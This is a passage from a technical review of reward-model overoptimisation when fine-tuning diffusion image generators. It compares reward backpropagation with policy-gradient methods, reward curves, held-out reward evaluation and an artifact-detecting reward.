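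Gao and colleagues link the coefficients $a$ and $b$ to different kinds of error. Independent noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy from the start, which lowers $a$. Errors on answers unlike the reward model's training data bend the curve down, and $b$ measures how strongly. In the detail example, for instance, an error that grows with the square of $s$ gives $d(1.41 - 0.5d)$, which has the best-of-$n$ form. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$. A larger language model, by contrast, reached its peak at nearly the same KL as a smaller one.

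Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and also for the same over-optimization. KL increases even when a change has nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two rewards at first and reached a higher peak gold reward.

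Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports something similar for image generators.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

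### How far a given number of comparisons can take a model

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold rewards, but they had no simple formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a paper from September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

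$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. Even a perfect method could therefore do no better than pick the best answer in the data that suits the prompt. If $m$ answers suit the prompt, the best is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, which grows very slowly with $m$. A KL budget of $K$ also limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

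The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Collecting 1,000 times as many comparisons adds about 7 to the budget. If the rule carried over to images, going from PickScore's 584,000 choices to the 5 million votes behind the Arena reward model would add about 2.

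The formula describes what the best use of the data could achieve, so its curve levels off where those of Gao and colleagues turn down. Aouad and colleagues show that a reward model can come close to this limit, using one whose score is the average true reward given the data. If the data contain no information about an answer, the model gives it an average score. Such a model has no gap in expectation, however hard a method optimises against it. Ordinary reward models lack this guarantee, and the one in the detail example gives its highest scores to the images furthest from its data.

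Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

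Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. The experiments measured the height of the peak, whereas the advice about the KL budget comes from the theory. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers a language model had already produced instead of fine-tuning it.

### Why these laws may not carry over to diffusion models

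As of late 2026, no published work appears to have fitted any of these laws to a diffusion model. The closest experiment is in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which steered a small simulated diffusion model towards a chosen target reward. The true reward rose almost in line with the target at first, then fell as the target increased further.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the true reward, they used an image classifier with a randomly initialised layer on top, which happened to favour colourful scenes. A second network learned to predict this reward from noisy examples, and its gradient steered each denoising step. Higher target rewards raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward. They kept the generator's weights fixed and plotted the results against the target reward rather than KL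 divergence.

Later work has also used other axes. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) plots proxy and gold scores over training, and the baseline methods' gold scores fall sharply as their proxy scores climb. Two studies looked at best-of-$n$ for images. *Flash-BoN* (2026) measures computing time. When ImageReward picked the images, its average score jumped from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch and then stayed flat, and the selected images tended towards one narrow style. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) counts samples and finds that a perfect choice among about eight images from the base model was as good as one image from a generator trained with Flow-GRPO, though it judged images on correctness rather than human preference.

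KL is harder to measure for diffusion models than for language models, which give the exact probability of every word they write. For diffusion models, researchers usually rely on the KL summed over the denoising steps. This sum can exceed the KL between the finished images, because two models can produce the same images through different intermediate steps. A law fitted to the sum could therefore have different coefficients for each sampler.

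A bigger difference is that reward backpropagation uses the reward's gradient. Gao and colleagues tested methods that use only the score, so training could favour an answer with a large error only after that answer turned up by chance. Reward backpropagation can move directly toward such errors. It follows the slope of $v$ plus the slope of the error $e$, and the slope of $e$ can be large even where $e$ is small. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000s)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A reward model can therefore rank images well and still push the generator in a bad direction, which is also how adversarial examples work.

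This undermines the earlier argument that two methods at the same proxy reward have the same gap. That argument depends on each method treating all images with the same score alike, but a gradient can favour images whose score comes mostly from error.

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, raised the ImageReward score quickly but produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) left the generator unchanged and used the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise. In a small test model, every sample was outside the model's normal range after 1,000 steps. Neither result shows that a method using only the reward score would have done better at the same reward, and DDPO, which does not use the reward's gradient, also destroyed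 its images.

Unlike direct changes to an image or its starting noise, reward backpropagation is constrained to changing weights that the generator uses for every prompt. When the gradient of the reward model's error differs in direction from image to image, much of its effect should therefore cancel out across a batch. The effects add up when the gradient points the same way for most images, as it would if the reward model overvalued fine detail.

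## Reward curves on training and unseen prompts

Most papers that introduce a fine-tuning method don't measure the reward model's error. Their main result is a reward curve, which plots the average proxy reward against the amount of training. A faster method has a steeper curve, but how much faster it looks depends on how the researchers generated the scored images and measured the amount of training.

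### What the height of a curve measures

Each point on the curve is the average score of images from one checkpoint, and that score can change with the sampler used to make them. Policy gradient methods train with a sampler that adds noise at every step, but users normally run a deterministic one. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with DDPO. After 200 training steps, the model scored 21.33 with the noisy sampler and 21.17 with the deterministic one, while the base model scored 20.69 with the deterministic one. Comparing the trained model's noisy-sampler score with the base model's deterministic score would overstate the gain by a third.

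With flow matching, noise can instead lower the score. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that reward models learn from clean images, so the noise in Flow-GRPO's training images makes the reward models' scores less reliable. Flow-GRPO also uses fewer denoising steps in training than in testing, so its training and test scores would differ even on the same prompts.

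The number of denoising steps can also change the size of the gain. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SD-Turbo, a generator built to work in one to four steps, on the LAION aesthetic score. Their method raised the score on unseen prompts by 1.0 with one denoising step and by 2.4 with eight.

A reward curve can also fall. In a second run, Sheng and colleagues followed training until the reward collapsed at step 1,476. A collapse like this is a failure to optimise the proxy reward and, unlike overoptimisation, is easy to see on the curve.

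### Images, updates and hours

The horizontal axis can show the number of images scored, the number of gradient steps (updates to the weights), or wall-clock time. Suppose method A reaches a certain reward in ten hours, after 300 updates of 64 images each, and method B reaches the same reward in five hours, after 100 updates of 1,000 images each. A uses about a fifth as many images as B (19,200 versus 100,000), but B needs a third as many updates and half the time.

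The most useful horizontal axis for a reward curve depends on which part of training takes the most time or money. If people or a large vision-language model score the images, the number of images scored may largely determine the time and money needed. With a small reward model such as PickScore, generating images and computing gradients take most of the time. Wall-clock time includes all of these steps, but it also depends on the hardware and on how well the researchers optimised each program.

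Training runs that generate the same number of images can make different numbers of reward evaluations. DRaFT-LV makes three for each image it generates, because it also scores two extra versions of the finished image. Zhang and colleagues plot reward against images generated, and separately against GPU hours. One version of their method scored a prediction of the finished image at every denoising step, while another scored only three predictions per image and estimated the remaining scores. The plot against images generated doesn't show that the first version makes many more calls to the reward model. The version with three scores still did better on both plots, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the step-by-step scores.

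A statement such as "25 times faster" compares two curves at one chosen reward score. The ratio can be very different at another score, and it is undefined above the highest score the slower curve reaches.

### The speed claims of 2023

In 2023, two groups reported that reward backpropagation was far faster than DDPO, then the leading policy gradient method. Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster. DDPO had reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Clark and colleagues got this figure from DDPO's developers because the published results came from a faulty implementation of the reward. If the ratio applies at that score, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates at its batch size of four. The same experiment, on 45 animal names, later ended in diversity collapse.

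Prabhudesai and colleagues claimed that AlignProp was 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Prabhudesai and colleagues appear to multiply HPSv2 scores by 10, so 2.8 corresponds to 0.28 on the scale Clark and colleagues use.

That target was low. The base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts and AlignProp reached 3.30, so the comparison covers only about the first tenth of AlignProp's gain. DDPO ended at 2.87, so no ratio can be computed above that score. AlignProp started much faster and finished higher, but the factor of about 25 applies only to one point near the bottom of the curve.

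The factors of 200 and 25 don't show that DRaFT was faster than AlignProp, because the two groups used different rewards and compared the methods at different reward levels.

### How many denoising steps the gradient should pass through

The two groups also disagreed about how far to backpropagate the reward gradient through the denoising process. The table shows AlignProp's HPSv2 scores divided by 10 so that both groups' scores are on the same scale.

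| Denoising steps the gradient passes through | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2695 | 0.274 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 | 0.291 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 | |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 | 0.314 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 | |
| All 50 | 0.3033 | |
| Random number from 0 to 50 | | 0.330 |

DRaFT did best when it backpropagated the reward gradient through one to ten denoising steps, and much worse with 30 or 50. AlignProp improved when the number of steps rose from one to ten, and improved again when the number was random. However, both methods had trouble with backpropagation through the full chain, which led to diversity collapse in AlignProp. A random number between 0 and 50 is ten or fewer in about a fifth of updates, so AlignProp's best setting mixes backpropagation through a few steps with backpropagation through many.

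The results conflict most clearly at one step, where DRaFT gained 0.077 over its base model and AlignProp only 0.017. DRaFT's one-step run also scored higher than AlignProp's best run. This suggests that AlignProp's one-step run was undertrained or poorly tuned, and that its table overstates the benefit of backpropagating through more steps. The runs also differed in learning rate (0.0002 for DRaFT and 0.001 for AlignProp), training length, prompts and Stable Diffusion version, any of which could have contributed.

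Clark and colleagues traced the problem with backpropagating through many sampling steps to the size of the gradients, which grew rapidly with the number of steps. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set limit, helped the 50-step version considerably when the limit was very strict, but it still performed worse than the one-step version. The one-step version was much less sensitive to the limit and performed almost the same with values from 0.001 to 1,000.

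The equation for a flow-matching sampler explains the growth. If each step computes $x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i v_\theta(x_i)$, where $h_i$ is the step size and step 1 is the last, the effect of the weights on the finished image is

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -\sum_i h_i \Big[\prod_{j<i}\Big(I - h_j \frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_j}\Big)\Big] \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}.$$

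The product carries the effect of step $i$ through all the later steps. If every factor enlarged the gradient by 10%, the contribution of the tenth step from the end would grow by a factor of 2.4 and the fiftieth's by a factor of more than 100, so the early steps would dominate the update.

Prabhudesai and colleagues argued that a gradient through only the last few steps might not change a picture's content, which the early steps determine. But all steps share the same weights, so training on the last step also changes the early ones. Clark and colleagues tested this by using weights trained with DRaFT-1, which uses the gradient of only the last step, for part of the sampling process. The images changed substantially only when these weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

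Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train the early steps without the long product in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. Their simplest method, FlowBP-Sparse, picks random steps from the whole process and treats each step's input as fixed, which removes the product from the equation. FlowBP-Bridge splits the process in two and keeps a single factor to connect the halves. FlowBP-Lagrange also keeps one factor, but crosses each half in a single jump. The jump's direction is a weighted combination of the network's predictions at several steps.

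The researchers trained three generators with HPSv2.1 as the reward and scored images for 400 unseen prompts. For comparison, they ran four earlier methods, including DRTune, which also trains scattered sampling steps without the product, and LeapAlign, which covers the whole sampling process in two leaps.

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | SD3.5-M | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
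| Base model | None | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 |
| ReFL | One late step | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 |
| DRTune | Scattered steps | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.412 |
| LeapAlign | Two steps, one factor | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Scattered steps | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Scattered steps, one factor | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Several steps, one factor | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 |

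The FlowBP methods gained 6% to 26% more reward than DRaFT-LV, so reaching the early steps may help a little once the long product is gone. But DRTune also reaches those steps and did no better than ReFL. DRTune scores a prediction of the finished image, while the FlowBP methods score the image itself, so part of their advantage may come from giving the reward model a better input. Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have tuned them better.

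Current evidence suggests that backpropagating through many denoising steps does more harm than ignoring the early steps. A method that trains only the last step still gets most of the available gain in proxy reward.

### Faster methods since 2025

Flow-GRPO has replaced DDPO as the usual baseline in newer policy gradient papers, many of which try to speed it up by dividing the credit for an image among its denoising steps. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) attributes Flow-GRPO's slow progress to giving every step equal credit. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* predicts the finished image after each step, scores the prediction, and credits the step with the change in score. It reports better sample efficiency and faster convergence than Flow-GRPO.

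Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, train only a middle range of denoising steps. Their method, AdaScope, starts training once the predicted image's match to the prompt has settled and stops once the predicted reward has levelled off. They report a 59% cut in computation, although their introduction describes a cut to 59%, which would be a 41% saving. They argue that training on the late steps adds little reward and makes reward hacking worse. DRaFT-LV trains on those late steps and raises the reward very quickly. The two results may not conflict, because AdaScope's policy gradient and DRaFT-LV's reward backpropagation use the late steps differently, and a method can raise the score while making the images worse.

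*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest recent speed claim: 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time, in comparisons on four single rewards. On GenEval, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT started lower because it doesn't use classifier-free guidance, which raises the same base model's score to 0.63. Leaving out guidance also saves a second run of the network at every denoising step, so some of the speedup comes from faster iterations.

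GenEval measures correctness, so this result is weak evidence about learned preference scores. Flow-GRPO also trained a generator on PickScore for about 4,000 iterations, and it scored 23.50 on PickScore for unseen prompts. A DiffusionNFT generator scored 23.80 after 1,700 iterations, even though it had trained on five rewards at once.

Zheng and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, uses a separate copy of the generator to make the training images. Fully updating this copy after every iteration gave the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed. With very slow updates, training was stable but took too long, so they start with fast updates and slow them down later.

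DiffusionNFT generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts per round, or more than a million images over 1,000 rounds. The FlowBP runs on FLUX used 300 updates of 64 images, or 19,200. The rewards and generators differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap fits the expectation that using the reward's gradient reduces the number of images needed.

### What unseen prompts can reveal

Validation reward tests whether a fast method has raised its score by learning tricks that work only on its training prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on 50 animal names with the aesthetic score and tested on other animals. They also trained on 2,400 of the HPSv2 prompts and tested on the remaining 800. The table gives the average rewards after 100 epochs. Reward-weighted regression, an older method, fine-tunes on generated images and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

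| Method | Animals, training | Animals, unseen | HPSv2, training | HPSv2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 6.04 | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (base model) | 5.73 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 2.86 |

On HPSv2, every method scores higher on the unseen prompts than on the training prompts, but so does the base model, so gains over the base model are a better guide to generalisation. AlignProp gained 0.56 on the training prompts and 0.46 on the unseen ones, so about four fifths of its gain carried over. On the animal prompts, AlignProp kept 96% of its gain and DDPO kept 81%. AlignProp, the faster method, therefore doesn't seem to have relied more on memorised prompts than DDPO did.

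Clark and colleagues used a harder test by taking the training and test prompts from different collections. DRaFT-1 scored 0.3332 on HPSv2's test prompts after training on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, compared with 0.3467 after training on HPSv2's own training prompts. That is 83% of the gain. Photographs did worst, with 68%. (They also tested a generator trained on one reward model with another, which is a separate question.)

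High reward on training or unseen prompts does not show that the images are better. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a generator that drew the same top-scoring picture for every animal would get a perfect validation reward and still be useless.

In the AlignProp paper, Prabhudesai and colleagues note that too much training on rewards like the aesthetic score can make images stop matching their prompts, so they stopped training at the seventh epoch. If the generator in the table did train for all 100 epochs, it may have this problem, but its score of 8.71 on unseen animals would not show it.

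Reward models that take the prompt as input have the same weakness when their errors are similar across prompts. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2 using only the 45 animal names as prompts, and it applied the learned style to other subjects. They describe HPSv2 as favouring colourful but less photorealistic images. A generator that learns to add colour will also add it for new prompts, and HPSv2 will reward it there too. The validation reward therefore includes the error $e$ from the earlier equation $r = v + e$, just as the training reward does.

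Validation reward can show that the diffusion model has memorised its training prompts, but not that the reward model makes errors on both training and unseen prompts. A developer who trains until the validation curve levels off may therefore continue long after the images have started to get worse.

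## Scoring the same images with other reward models

Cross-reward evaluation scores the images with a second reward model that was held out of training. This can reveal errors that validation reward misses, as long as the second model's errors differ from those of the proxy. If both scores rise, the images may really be better, but if only the proxy reward rises, training has probably exploited errors in the proxy.

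Most recent papers on fine-tuning methods also score images with reward models that weren't used in training. *MEND* (2026) trains the open generator SD3.5-M on PickScore and also scores its images with HPSv2.1, HPSv3, ImageReward, an aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Papers on the fine-tuning methods TDPO, VARD and GARDO report held-out scores too.

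### What a second score measures

The Gaussian example of preference plus error extends to a second reward model. Write the proxy as $r_1 = v + e_1$ and the held-out score as $r_2 = v + e_2$, where $v$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have variance 1 and neither error depends on $v$. Tilting the base distribution by $\exp(r_1)$ raises the average of each quantity by its covariance with $r_1$:

$$\Delta v = 1, \qquad \Delta r_1 = 2, \qquad \Delta r_2 = 1 + \mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_2).$$

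| Covariance of the two errors | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in held-out score | Gain in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the reward models' errors are unrelated, the held-out score rises by as much as preference does. When the errors are identical, the two scores agree perfectly, even though half of the gain is error. Preference rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a researcher can't determine which case applies from the held-out score alone.

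### Training on PickScore and scoring with HPSv2

In 2023, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV in three ways and scored all the results with HPSv2. The table gives the average score over HPSv2's four groups of test prompts. The last column divides each model's gain over the base model by the gain from training directly on HPSv2 with HPSv2's training prompts.

| Generator | HPSv2 score | Share of the full gain |
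|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base model) | 0.2695 | 0% |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.2870 | 21% |
| Trained on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3349 | 78% |
| Trained on HPSv2 with its own prompts | 0.3536 | 100% |
| SDXL Base 0.9, for comparison | 0.2773 | |

Changing the training prompts reduced the gain by about a fifth, much as it did for DRaFT-1, while changing the reward model reduced it by about four fifths. The larger reduction is surprising because HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network.

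If both runs had optimized their rewards equally far, the simple model above would imply that at most a fifth of the full HPSv2 gain was a gain in preference. The real share could be much higher, for two reasons. First, Clark and colleagues didn't report how much the PickScore run raised PickScore itself, and a run that made less progress on its own reward would also have raised HPSv2 less. Second, HPSv2 learned from the preferences of hired contractors, while PickScore learned from users judging images for their own prompts. A generator could please one group much more than the other even if both reward models were accurate.

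SDXL Base 0.9, a newer and larger generator, scores 0.0078 higher on HPSv2 than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fine-tuning raised the older model's score by 0.0841, nearly 11 times as much. With HPSv2 scores multiplied by 100, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted win rate over the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 of 69% for SDXL and 99.98% for the fine-tuned model. People's tastes differ too much for 99.98% to be plausible. Fine-tuning may well have made the older model's pictures more attractive than SDXL's, since SDXL had no comparable training on HPSv2, but the size of the lead probably overstates the improvement.

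DRaFT-LV learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and reached a higher HPSv2 score when trained on HPSv2. When both methods were trained on PickScore, the table lists HPSv2 scores of 0.2870 for DRaFT-LV and 0.2875 for DRaFT-1, so the faster method had no advantage on the held-out reward. Without their PickScore results, it is unclear whether DRaFT-LV had a wider gap between its training and held-out scores.

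### Following a held-out score during training

Scores taken throughout training can show when two reward models begin to disagree, which a final score can't. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked PickScore while training a generator on a new reward model, DiNa-LRM. DiNa-LRM is built on SD3.5-M and scores images in that generator's compressed representation, so training doesn't need to decode each image into pixels first. They trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 pairs from HPSv3's data.

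The first experiment fine-tuned SD3.5-M with ReFL for 150 updates of 256 images, using DiNa-LRM as the proxy reward. The DiNa-LRM score and the held-out PickScore rose together. In a second run with the same settings but HPSv3 as the proxy, both HPSv3 and PickScore rose more slowly. At this early stage, the run with the faster rise in proxy reward also had the faster rise in PickScore.

A longer run with a fast variant of Flow-GRPO also began with both scores rising, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people who weren't in the prompts, and it drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic picture. Liu and colleagues noticed that DiNa-LRM tends to give higher scores to images with people, which would explain the added people.

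The proxy had also begun to fluctuate or level off by then, so unstable training may have caused part of the decline in PickScore. PickScore is also not necessarily right when the two disagree. It matched human choices 69.5% of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 71.5% for DiNa-LRM. The pictures are better evidence, because adding a person the user didn't request is a mistake whichever score is more accurate. The anime style is less clearly a mistake, since some users may like it.

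This study doesn't show whether the decline starts sooner with reward backpropagation than with policy gradient methods, because the ReFL run was short and the decline appeared only in the longer Flow-GRPO run.

A held-out score can also fall because the held-out reward model measures something different from the training reward. *GRPO-Guard* combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a "gold score", scaled so that the base model scores 1. The table gives this score for Flow-GRPO generators trained on three different rewards.

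| Training reward | Training steps | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1,020 | 1.16 |
| GenEval (correct objects) | 1,860 | 0.84 |
| Text rendering (correct lettering) | 480 | 0.88 |

The gold score rose only when the training reward was a model of human preference. Training on PickScore may have improved the images more than training on the other two rewards did, or PickScore's scores may agree more closely with those of the models behind the gold score. The table is consistent with both explanations.

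*Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. Training on GenEval raised CLIPScore, but PickScore fell late in training. The researchers explain that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images that its object detector recognises easily, while PickScore also reflects how attractive an image is. If so, the fall in PickScore matters to someone who wants attractive pictures, but it doesn't show that GenEval miscounted objects.

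### Four training rewards and eight scores

Hong and colleagues published a broader comparison in January 2026. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It generates an image one discrete code at a time, much as a language model generates words. The step at which its training breaks down may therefore be weak evidence about diffusion models. The tests of the reward models apply better to diffusion models, because a reward model scores the finished image without any information about how the generator made it.

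They trained the generator for about 3,000 steps in each of four settings:

- HPSv2 alone.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Eight scores were recorded during training. HPSv2, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic score and DeQA, an image-quality model, mainly measure how good an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore (based on a model's answer to whether the image shows what the prompt describes) measure how well the image matches the prompt. UnifiedReward measures both how good the image looks and how well it matches the prompt.

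Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that model's own score but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any setting. Training on the combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. The HPSv2 run's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200, so the researchers plotted only the steps before the collapse.

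Hong and colleagues interpret the falling scores as reward hacking. Some of the declines could instead reflect a trade-off, as in the GenEval example, because a plain picture of the right objects may be less attractive than a colourful picture of the wrong ones. It is harder to explain this way why PickScore did not rise, since PickScore and HPSv2 are both supposed to predict the same human preferences.

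The HPSv2 run produced oversaturated colours, as did Clark and colleagues' diffusion model trained on the same reward. The runs on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. All four settings produced distorted shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The researchers called these distortions artifacts and suspected that the reward models barely penalised them.

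### Testing the scorers on distorted images

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A reward model got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The last column, which leaves out ties, is calculated from their counts.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
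|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |

Random guesses on 202 pairs would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPSv2 and DeQA scored within that range, so they were no better than guessing on these pairs. The aesthetic score was slightly below the range, which suggests it tends to favour the distorted images. A developer who trained on HPSv2 and checked the result with DeQA and the aesthetic score could therefore see all three scores rise while the images became more distorted.

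UnifiedReward, Grounding DINO and ORM often gave both images the same score, but when the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. A training method that compares images within a group gets no information from a tie, so these rewards would do little to discourage distortions that don't change their scores.

The test measures how well the scorers detect artifacts, which isn't quite the same as how well they predict preference. The labellers did not say which image in each pair they liked better. People might still prefer a distorted image if it has a better composition, and HPSv2 would then be right to score it higher.

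The last row of the table is a reward that Hong and colleagues designed to fill this gap. ArtifactReward asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the image scores 0.75.

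The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question they asked the model, leaving its weights unchanged. In each round, a program tried several wordings, collected images that the model had classified wrongly, and had a language model revise the wording to avoid those mistakes. The program kept the wordings that led the model to assign the highest probability to the correct answers. The final question lists specific problems, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

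ArtifactReward's 80% may be somewhat inflated, because Hong and colleagues assembled both the test pairs and the images used to improve the question. The other scorers had no such preparation for this kind of image. Even so, the result shows that a general vision-language model can detect many distortions that HPSv2 misses.

### A different judge

Hong and colleagues also evaluated the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For a prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The total weights these ratings by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The table includes results for the larger Janus-Pro-7B, and "AR" stands for ArtifactReward.

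| Training reward | 1B realism | 1B aesthetic | 1B total | 7B realism | 7B aesthetic | 7B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 + AR | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO + AR | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.494 |
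| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| ORM + AR | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 | 0.636 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + AR | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

Training the smaller generator on HPSv2 raised GPT-4o's ratings of its images on all three measures, including realism. This complicates the claim of reward hacking, because lower scores from some reward models didn't mean the images were worse overall. Training the larger generator on the same reward raised its aesthetic rating but lowered its realism, consistency and total ratings. One likely reason is that its images were already fairly realistic, so HPSv2 had less room to improve them and oversaturation and distortion could do more damage.

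Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting. When the reward included HPSv2, adding ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic rating, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less saturated colours. If people like the saturated pictures, they may not consider the change an improvement.

GPT-4o's ratings are not human judgements either, and because GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward are both vision-language models, they might overlook the same flaws. Hong and colleagues report that training the smaller generator on HPSv2 raised GPT-4o's realism rating by more than a quarter, but the score for how faithfully images depict reality on EvalAlign, another automated benchmark, fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757. On both benchmarks, ArtifactReward improved the results, and HPSv2 alone lowered the realism scores of the larger generator's images.

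### Shared networks and shared tastes

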